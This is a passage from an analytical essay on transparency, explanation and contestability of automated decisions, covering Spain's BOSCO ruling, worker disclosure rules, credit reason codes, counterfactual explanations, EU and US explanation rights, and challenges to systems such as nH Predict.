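Rejected applicants, including a retired widow, contacted Civio. According to FSFE, the widow was entitled to the discount even if her income was above the normal limit. In 2018 Civio asked the government for BOSCO's source code. Spain's transparency council granted access to technical documents and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. A government official had warned that attackers who studied the code might steal data about applicants, such as whether they were victims of domestic violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

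The Supreme Court overturned those decisions in September 2025 and ordered the government to hand over the code. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the court accepted that copyright protected BOSCO and that disclosure could make attacks more serious, but held that the lower courts had failed to weigh these risks against the public interest. The security warning applied to all software, so accepting it on its own would prevent anyone from ever obtaining a public body's code. Spain had also published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Copyright mattered less because the state had created BOSCO for public purposes, not to sell it. The government could also limit misuse by requiring Civio to keep the code confidential.

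The court also considered the risk of mistakes in BOSCO. Errors would be hard to notice because the software gives no reasons, and it would repeat them because it is automatic. No independent authority was checking such programs. The court concluded that the government's description of how BOSCO worked wasn't enough, because only the code could show exactly whether the program followed the law. In Colorado, programmers wrote benefits software that departed from state policy, and an accurate summary of that policy would not have revealed the difference.

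Only the ruling's general principle applies to any public algorithm that affects citizens, although Civio (2025) claims that the ruling itself does. The court wrote only that transparency may "on occasion" require access to source code, and it based its conclusion on the facts about BOSCO. A government that licensed a commercial product such as COMPAS would have a stronger copyright argument against disclosure. The ruling has no direct force outside Spain. Since 2016, France has treated source code as a government document that its government must release in certain circumstances, but FSFE reports that a Dutch court refused to release the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

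Civio won its case, but the government had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's management report for that year, which listed enforcing the ruling as a goal for 2026. Civio's public page about the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, still listed no delivery in August. According to the management report, Spanish public bodies failed to follow 1,266 transparency rulings between 2015 and March 2025.

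BOSCO is an important legal precedent for disclosure but provides little evidence of disclosure's practical effects, because Civio had already revealed significant errors in the software by 2019, six years before the ruling. Complaints from rejected applicants helped to expose those errors, which suggests that a transparency law should give outsiders access to test results and refusal rates as well as the code. The code would help them check for errors that nobody has complained about.

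### Telling workers about algorithms

Spain has also tried notifying the people affected. A 2021 law gave works councils the right to learn the parameters, rules and instructions behind the algorithms employers use to manage staff (BOE, 2021). Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, extends disclosure to each employee. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) describes the details, based on a legal briefing.

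Employers must tell staff in writing that they use automated decision systems. If the systems help to decide matters such as pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, employers must also explain the criteria and operating rules. New employees must receive this information before they start. Existing employees can ask for it, and the employer has 30 working days to reply. Employers must announce relevant changes by the day they take effect. They can't satisfy the duty to inform merely by citing a law or a collective agreement.

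This duty is more useful than a register in one respect, because the information reaches people who may never have thought to look for it. But it covers only employees, so the decree appears to give nothing to applicants whom a screening tool rejects, although they may have rights under data protection law. An employer could also describe the criteria accurately but so vaguely that an employee can't tell what would change their pay.

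The first replies to existing staff were due only around mid-November, so it is too early to know whether the decree has changed how employers behave. Trade unions may benefit from the decree more than individual workers. One worker who learns that "customer ratings" affect which shifts people get can do little with that fact, but a union with replies from 200 workers could compare them with the shifts those workers actually got. Spain's largest unions already treat transparency as a bargaining tool, and CCOO's *La regulación laboral de la gestión algorítmica* (2026) applies the reasoning of the BOSCO ruling to the workplace.

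### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

Deployers often object that people who know the rules will game them, and they are sometimes right. If an employer reveals that its software counts skills from the job advertisement, applicants will copy those skills into their CVs, and the score will become less informative.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that people can game these systems in far fewer situations than deployers claim. Whether they can depends on how closely the measured facts are tied to what the deployer cares about, how easily people can change those facts, and whether the changes would lead to wrong decisions. A borrower who learns that missed payments lower a credit score can respond by paying on time, which is what the lender wanted. BOSCO's eligibility conditions are already in published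 law, so code that translates them accurately contains no secrets that a cheat could exploit.

Fraud detection is the hardest case. If a tax office publishes a rule that it inspects every deduction above €5,000, some people will claim €4,990. It could respond by also inspecting a random share $q$ of smaller claims. Suppose a cheat gains $g$ if the office does not inspect the claim and pays a penalty $F$ if it does. Cheating loses money on average when $qF > (1-q)g$, or

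$$q > \frac{g}{g+F}.$$

With a gain of €1,000 and a penalty of €15,000, the office needs to inspect more than 6.25% of the smaller claims. It can publish this whole policy without making cheating profitable, provided its inspections reliably find fraud and people respond to the odds. A penalty this large would be unjust if the office often mistook errors for fraud, as Michigan's did.

Even justified secrecy rarely has to be total. An agency can disclose that a fraud model exists, what kinds of data it uses and how often its flags are wrong, while showing the exact weights only to a court or an independent auditor.

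### Whether publication leads to understanding

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a deeper objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. For example, it may come without the power to change anything, it can bury important facts in a mass of disclosed material, and it favours seeing a system over understanding it. They also argue that if an algorithm's effects come from a wider arrangement of people, data, institutions and code, looking inside the algorithm is the wrong approach and the whole arrangement needs examining.

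Disclosing a system's code or model weights doesn't fully explain the decisions people face. X published its ranking code, but the code alone can't show why one person saw one post. In the Dutch childcare affair, the model's weights would have revealed its use of nationality, but not that officials demanded a year's allowance back over a missing signature.

The objection is weaker for systems like BOSCO. A programmer and a lawyer can compare its instructions with the eligibility rules one at a time. The public can benefit from their work without reading any code, just as most people benefit from analysts who can read a company's accounts. But this only works if competent outsiders have the time and money to look, and Civio spent seven years on one program.

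People affected by an automated decision often need something to compare it with. In August 2020, after cancelling exams because of the pandemic, England used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide university places. The exams regulator published a long technical report on results day, but few pupils needed to read it because many could compare their grade with the one their teachers had proposed. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' proposed grades. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades four days after the results came out.

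The system was fairly transparent, and protest was easy because hundreds of thousands of people received their results on the same morning. Job applicants and welfare claimants receive decisions one at a time and usually have nothing like a teacher's grade to compare them with. Publishing error rates and refusal rates for different groups would give them a partial substitute.

### Whether machines face a double standard

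Another objection is that human decision-makers are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics often demand a level of detail about algorithmic decisions that nobody demands about human ones. A judge explains a sentence by citing reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime, and appeal courts don't examine what happened in the judge's brain. People's accounts of their own reasons can also be incomplete or wrong. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithmic decisions should be required to give reasons, as people's explanations do, but not a full account of the algorithm's inner workings.

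This is right about what an affected person can reasonably expect, since a refused borrower has little use for a million model weights. But it doesn't settle what overseers should be able to see. Because automation concentrates power, a mistake in BOSCO can affect every household in the country that applies. Someone who demands more scrutiny of the software may therefore be applying a single standard, that scrutiny should increase with the number of people at risk.

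Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein give a further reason in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018): algorithms can be inspected in ways that minds can't. An employer accused of discrimination can always say that a rejected candidate seemed less motivated, and may sincerely believe it. Investigators can examine what outcome an algorithm's designers chose for it to predict and which data they trained it on. They can also change one fact about an applicant and run the model again, whereas a human recruiter can't reconsider the same application as though seeing it for the first time.

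The records that automated hiring systems keep can make hiring decisions much easier to study. Patrick Kline's team had to invent job applications to measure discrimination by employers, but Bommasani and colleagues could study real applications because pymetrics had kept the scores.

But Kleinberg and colleagues make their case conditional on rules that require organisations to keep the training data, the stated objective and the versions of the model they used, and to open them to investigators when there is a dispute. Organisations whose systems give varying answers to the same input would also need to log each output, since running the model again might not reproduce it. Colorado's benefits software kept no record of the decisions within each case, and Northpointe kept its system's weights secret. Both systems were harder to examine than a human official, whom a lawyer can at least call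 as a witness.

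## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Transparency means disclosing information about a system in general, while explanation means telling an affected person why the system produced this output in their case. An organisation can provide either without the other. A lender with a secret formula can still tell an applicant that it refused the loan because of missed payments, and Spain could publish all of BOSCO's code without telling any household why it got a red flag.

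### Why organisations owe people reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to score teachers' performance, and used the scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses Bax's question to introduce an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This means being able to influence the rules, plan one's behaviour to meet them, and get mistakes corrected, all of which are hard without knowing the rules. She thinks the interest is strong enough to support a right to explanation in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Some of these institutions are private, so she can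 answer the view that a private lender owes rejected applicants nothing. If people need credit for ordinary plans, they can't simply stay away from lenders.

Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of unfairness would be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs and was turned down for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, so Vredenburgh argues that they need to know why an employer considers a factor relevant, not just that it counted against them.

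Her proposal has to be affordable for organisations and simple enough for people to use, so she asks for a plain account of the main rules, with free experts to help people apply it, rather than a full reconstruction of each decision. In Robodebt, one of her examples, knowing about the income averaging was enough for people to challenge a debt.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare to support a right. Robodebt is a problem for this view because a single faulty method produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

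Cordasco and Véliz made a narrower objection in the Journal of Business Ethics in 2026. They argued that requiring reliable and checkable explanations makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover what makes a good choice as they go along. This may be true of choosing a research director, but the objection is much weaker for a credit scorecard, because the lender fixes its criteria in advance.

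### Reason codes on a scorecard

A reason code is a short standard phrase for a factor that lowered someone's score. Suppose a lender gives every applicant 500 points, adds points for four factors, and approves anyone who reaches 620. One applicant gets these results:

| Factor | Points earned | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Card utilisation (share of the card limit in use) | 10 | 60 | 50 |
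| Missed payments | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 10 |

The total is

$$500 + 40 + 10 + 0 + 30 = 580,$$

so the lender refuses the loan. It then sorts the factors by shortfall and reports the largest, which are missed payments and card utilisation.

Because a scorecard only adds up points, each shortfall is exactly the number of points the applicant lost on that factor compared with a perfect score. But the lender could instead compare the applicant with the average for everyone who applied, or for those who only just passed, as the official commentary on US credit rules suggests. Suppose people who only just pass average 40 points for history, 45 for utilisation, 20 for missed payments and 20 for income. Our applicant is 35 points behind them on utilisation and 20 behind on missed payments, so utilisation becomes the main reason. Both lists of reasons are accurate, but neither shows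 the applicant how much would have to change.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what would have produced a different result. In the paper's example, a lender tells a rejected applicant who earned £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. The lender doesn't have to explain how its model works, so the method can be used even when the model is hard to interpret.

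To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for an altered version of the applicant that gets the desired score and differs as little as possible from the real one:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the list of facts about the applicant, $x'$ is the altered list, $f(x')$ is the score the model gives it, and $y'$ is the target score. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and $d$ measures how far the altered facts are from the real ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. In practice the computer finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target.

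The distance needs to put facts measured in different units, such as pounds and percentages, on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for fact $k$ and the middle value. This formula also tends to favour answers that change only one or two facts, which are easier to understand.

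Our applicant needs 40 more points. Suppose they use 85% of their card limit, and the scorecard gives 50 points for using 30%. Suppose also that they have missed three payments, and that someone who had missed only one would earn 40 points. If the typical gap is 20 percentage points for utilisation and one for missed payments, the distances are

$$\frac{85-30}{20} = 2.75 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3-1}{1} = 2.$$

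The search prefers the second, and the lender would tell the applicant that it would have approved them if they had missed one payment instead of three. This is true, but nobody can go back and make a payment on time. If the lender keeps missed payments fixed, lower utilisation is the only single change that works, since

$$500 + 40 + 50 + 0 + 30 = 620.$$

Perfect marks for history and income would bring the total only to 610.

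Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average predicted grade. For the two Black students, the answer included being white, which revealed that the model used race against them. For the three white students, the answer included only the exam score. A counterfactual can therefore leave out race even when the model uses it.

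### What recourse can and cannot do

Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better outcome next time, assuming the decision was correct. Reducing card utilisation is one example, but our applicant may not be able to do it. If their card limit is £5,000, they owe £4,250 and would have to pay off £2,750 to reach 30% utilisation. Someone who has just asked for a loan may not have that much money, and borrowing it elsewhere could lower another part of their score.

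The basic method doesn't account for such side effects, because it treats each fact as if it could change independently. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because people can use a counterfactual to look for errors in their data, and an error in one fact needn't affect the others. The defence is reasonable for finding errors, but someone who plans to change their finances needs to know what else will change.

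The applicant could also reach 30% by getting the card limit raised to about £14,200, which would improve their score without reducing their debt. This is one reason Vredenburgh prefers explanations of what makes people likely to repay over explanations of what changes a model's output.

The lender may also change its rules. If it raises the cut-off to 640 while the applicant is paying off the card, they will reach only 630 even with full marks for utilisation. A lender could prevent this by promising to honour its counterfactual for six months, provided nothing else about the applicant gets worse.

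Some people have no recourse because they can't change any of the facts that would alter the decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), developed a way to find out how many people this affects under models that add up weighted factors, as scorecards do. A lender could run this check before using a model. Someone whose file contains another person's missed payments needs a correction rather than recourse such as paying off a card.

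### Why explanations can disagree or mislead

The reasons for a scorecard's decision are easy to calculate because its points add up, but factors in a machine-learned model can interact. Suppose a model refuses people only if they have both missed payments and high credit utilisation. Fixing either problem would get the applicant approved. One method might attribute the refusal equally to both factors, while a counterfactual explanation might include only the one that is easier to change.

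Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each factor contributed to an output. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and SHAP averages the effect of adding a factor to different combinations of the others. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that such methods often disagree about which factors matter most, and that data scientists tend to resolve these disagreements with rules of thumb.

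Counterfactuals also depend on choices made by whoever sets up the search. In the law school test, one student had an average grade of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under a crude measure of distance, this student needed an average grade of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Under the recommended measure, the student's grade could stay at 2.7 if the exam score rose to 34.9.

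A dishonest deployer could exploit this freedom. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when they scored real people but looked harmless when LIME or SHAP examined them. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, which these models detected and scored with an innocent rule. Slack and colleagues then showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a model can appear to offer different groups equally easy recourse while a slight change to the data makes recourse up to 20 times easier for some of them. Neither paper measured how often deployers do this.

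Even honest deployers are limited in what they can explain. Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven (2023) proved that no method of weighting the factors in a decision can, for every model, both show people changes that would help and give similar explanations to people with nearly identical data.

Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only when people can interpret the model itself. This goes too far, because an auditor with access to a model can check a counterfactual however complex the model is. If a lender says that 30% credit utilisation would have led to approval, the auditor can enter 30% and see whether the model approves the application. It is harder to check what the lender left out, such as the influence of race or an easier change that would also have led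 to approval.

### American credit notices

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Our applicant's lender could comply by listing missed payments and card utilisation, without mentioning 30%.

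The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to the refusal, so that the applicant can check the file. Checking is useful because a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that about one in five consumers had an error on at least one credit report. But PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant's rights depend on how the lender got the information. An applicant with a bad rental record may therefore have different rights depending on the record's source, even though the harm is the same.

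Federal guidance on AI has changed more than these duties have. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that they couldn't choose a reason from the bureau's sample form unless it was the real one. The bureau later withdrew both documents. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first to 12 May 2025, when the bureau also withdrew many others.

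Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons stayed in force. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued a circular on 5 May 2026 applying the requirement to machine-learning models, including ones that lenders consider uninterpretable. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders. If his account is right, federal guidance is roughly back where it was in 2023. PYMNTS also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

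Two organisations sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 for eliminating or narrowing three protections in other parts of Regulation B, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center. The Center helps to represent the two organisations. Accurate reasons for a decision are less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination if the law against it is weaker.

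Colorado will require more than federal law does. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This should help people find false records, but a long list of data won't tell them which items mattered.

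### The European right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and showed her a score that suggested very good credit.

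Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 does give people this right when a decision falls under Article 22. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency's score can count as such a decision.

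The Court held that an organisation must explain, in plain terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It must do this however complex the system is. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. If CK's actual assessment differed from the one the agency showed her, the agency also has to explain the difference.

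The Court said it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual could therefore satisfy European law, though the Court left it to the Austrian court to decide whether one would in CK's case. Our lender could probably comply by identifying the data it used and telling the applicant that 30% utilisation would have led to approval.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell CK any more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow this blanket exclusion. An organisation that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see.

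This is a sensible compromise, because the company no longer judges its own claim and competitors don't automatically get its formula. But the affected person may still have to trust an official's assessment of evidence they can't see. The process can also be slow. An Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the Court of Justice explained what that ruling entitled her to.

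#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The explanation must come from the deployer, meaning whoever used the system to make the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. EU lawmakers have been revising the timetable for the rules on these uses.

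Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right applies whether or not the decision was solely automated. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mostly fills gaps left by the GDPR. An employer may still be unable to explain a decision, because it may know only that a vendor's software graded the applicant "low".

The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap. The recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so a scheme like Robodebt or a program like BOSCO would probably fall outside Article 86.

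### Whether people can use the explanations they get

Some evidence suggests that giving people information about their own credit changes their behaviour. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman studied more than 400,000 US student loan borrowers. Those who received messages saying they could look up their credit score were less likely than the others to pay late, and their scores rose slightly. This is encouraging about recourse, but the study tested messages about a score, not explanations of a refusal.

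Asking people whether they found an explanation helpful isn't a good way to test it. Malin Eiband and colleagues reported in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) that explanations containing no real information produced about as much trust as real ones. It would be better to ask refused applicants what would have changed the decision, then try their answers on the model. Someone who reads only "card utilisation" might reasonably pay off £500, which would lower our applicant's utilisation from 85% to 75%.

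Staff can't be relied on to look for reasons either. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had people act as loan officers, using an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. The study, featured in *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), found that people avoid examining an algorithm's reasons if doing so makes them morally uncomfortable. The law may therefore need to require lenders to explain refusals, even if they already have software that can produce explanations.

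Some notices don't even say what went wrong. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missing document or an unsigned form. Vredenburgh quotes a state senator, Vi Simpson, who said that people used to be able to call their caseworker and find out which it was, but had nobody to call after automation.

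## Challenging a decision and getting it overturned

Contestability is the practical ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. It differs from recourse, which accepts the decision, and from explanation, which leaves open whether the decision was correct. In the earlier scorecard example, the refused applicant could do nothing with the information that one missed payment instead of three would have meant approval. But if two of those missed payments belong to a stranger with the same name, that information becomes a reason to reverse the refusal.

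To get the decision reversed, the applicant has to see the file, prove the mistake to someone who can change the result, and do both while they still need the loan.

### Where a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five things whose absence can defeat a challenge:

| What is missing | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Spain's BOSCO software returns a red flag without saying why |
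| Evidence | A prisoner finds a wrong answer on a COMPAS form but can't show how much it mattered |
| A forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal |
| Standards | A reviewer hears the appeal but has no criteria for deciding it |
| A remedy | A credit bureau admits a mistake and leaves the file as it was |

A person needs all five. If someone had an 80% chance of getting each one, independently of the others, their chance of getting all five would be $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Guaranteeing everyone perfect reasons would raise that chance only to 41%. Stewart argues that lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on reasons and neglected evidence, by which he means the ability to check the data, compare one's treatment with other people's, or test the system.

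He supports this with 168 legal and regulatory cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended:

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

People with some access to the evidence won 101 of 109 cases, and people without it won one of 11. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Those with access won 92% to 94% of the time whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

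These numbers can't show that access causes success, and Stewart says selection almost certainly explains part of the gap. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a judge may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer about access in 47, which shows he was consistent but not that anyone else would agree.

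His coding rule may have built some of the result into the data. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. A weak case was therefore more likely to count as one without access. Some of the successes involved no challenge by an affected person. Amazon, for example, dropped a hiring tool after an internal audit. The paper's appendix also lists 14 finished cases without access, not 11, though still only one success.

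All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart uses them to argue that evidence isn't enough if the law protects the defendant. Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, often does. But judges dismissed these lawsuits at an early stage, before the companies had to hand over internal documents, so it is odd to say the plaintiffs had full access. Moving the six to the bottom row would change the success rates to 98% with access and 6% without it. The link between evidence and success would look even stronger, but Stewart would lose his main support for the claim that people with evidence still fail.

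People who can't get evidence about a system rarely win. The one who did won through public outcry, in a Californian case about frozen unemployment benefits. It is unknown how many of those who lost would have won with evidence.

### What shows that a decision was wrong

Suppose a lender approves only people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and ten applicants have files that each imply a 70% chance. The lender rejects all ten. About seven would have repaid, so the lender was wrong about them, even though it applied its threshold correctly to the data it had.

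*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines both kinds of error. Let $y$ be 1 if a person would repay and 0 if not, let $p(x)$ be the true chance of repayment for people with facts $x$, and let $\tau$ be the approval threshold. A decision is right about the person if the lender approves exactly when $y = 1$. It is right given the data if the lender approves exactly when $p(x) > \tau$. A real lender has to decide without knowing $y$ or $p$, using a model's estimate of $p$ and a record of $x$ that may contain mistakes.

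Both definitions measure a decision against the lender's own aims, so the lender can't dismiss a successful challenge as a difference of values. They don't help someone who thinks that the threshold is too strict or that the lender shouldn't consider certain facts.

The paper's main negative result is that standard explanations show only that a model is wrong about the applicant's case or a similar one. In one example, a model trained on German credit data rejected a person for a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. A larger loan should be harder to get, so one of these decisions is probably wrong. But the model may have been right to reject the smaller loan and wrong only in approving the larger one. This model was deliberately overfitted, and a better one might produce fewer such oddities, but the explanation still wouldn't show which decision was wrong.

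Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, false data, and relevant facts the system ignored.

#### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. The same data and method can therefore produce many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains ten such models, of which six would approve an applicant and four would reject her, and happens to use one of the four.

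If her data justify approval, the four are wrong. If her data justify rejection, the six are wrong. A model picked at random from the ten therefore has at least a

$$\min\left(\frac{6}{10}, \frac{4}{10}\right) = 40\%$$

chance of being wrong about her.

The lender's model rejected her, and that decision is wrong only if her data justify approval. Counting how many models approve or reject her can't establish whether they do, so the count doesn't mean the rejection has a 40% or 60% chance of being wrong. She can show that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of model, which the lender can't defend unless it has some reason to prefer its model to the other nine. Even if all ten models had agreed, the rejection could still be wrong, because they might have learned the same mistake from the same data.

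Reversing every such rejection would also, in effect, lower the lender's threshold, because people who benefit from an arbitrary choice don't appeal. Suppose 1,000 applicants are in her position, and each model approves a different 600 of them. If the 400 whom the lender rejects all appeal and win, the lender ends up approving all 1,000. Using the average of the ten models for everyone from the start would be fairer.

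#### False data and ignored facts

A decision is simplest to challenge when it rests on false data. An applicant whose credit file includes a stranger's missed payments needs to prove only that the record is wrong and that, with the record corrected, they would pass the lender's own scorecard.

Facts that the system ignored are harder to use. For example, an applicant may have missed payments while in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of extra facts will not be wrong more often on average. But a real lender probably has no data on how people repay after a hospital stay, so a member of staff has to guess. Applicants will also send only the facts that help them.

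Huang and Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026), seem more favourable to ordinary explanations, mainly because they ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn a decision. On their view, someone who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white can demand a review, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should reverse a decision, and they leave discrimination aside. The two papers are therefore mostly compatible, since a counterfactual can justify a review but will seldom be enough to overturn the decision.

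Both papers also imply that a person may need expert knowledge to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The model doesn't account for his condition, which could overturn the prediction, but he has to know enough medicine to see why it matters.

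### Letting people test the system

All three papers propose letting people enter altered facts into the system and see the result. Stewart's proposal is the most detailed. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the same model, and could then try up to 50 variations. The copy would return scores but not reveal how the model works.

His example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58. The employer then has to justify the differences, though Maria doesn't automatically get an interview.

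Some justifications would be reasonable. Maria also replaces two older technologies on her CV with two newer ones, which raises the score to 0.69, but these are different skills and the employer may need the newer ones. Random variation could also mislead her. If the software were as inconsistent as the platforms Privacy International tested, Maria would have to submit her unaltered CV several times before she could tell whether a change had affected her score.

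Fifty tests also run out quickly when facts have to be tested in combination. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a black woman who would have passed as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man, so testing race and sex separately would miss the problem. With $n$ suspect facts, each of which can take one other value, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to try. That is 31 for five facts and 63 for six, so fifty tests wouldn't cover every combination of six facts.

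Huang and Grote would give people case workers to help them choose good questions, while Stewart suggests standard sets of tests and publicly funded testers. Either would cost money, though probably less than a lawsuit. Deployers could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, as Slack and colleagues' experiments with deceptive models suggest. Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators to address this. Without them, a clean test result could be worse than no test, because it would make an honest complaint look unfounded.

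### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a November 2023 lawsuit over nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The software compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

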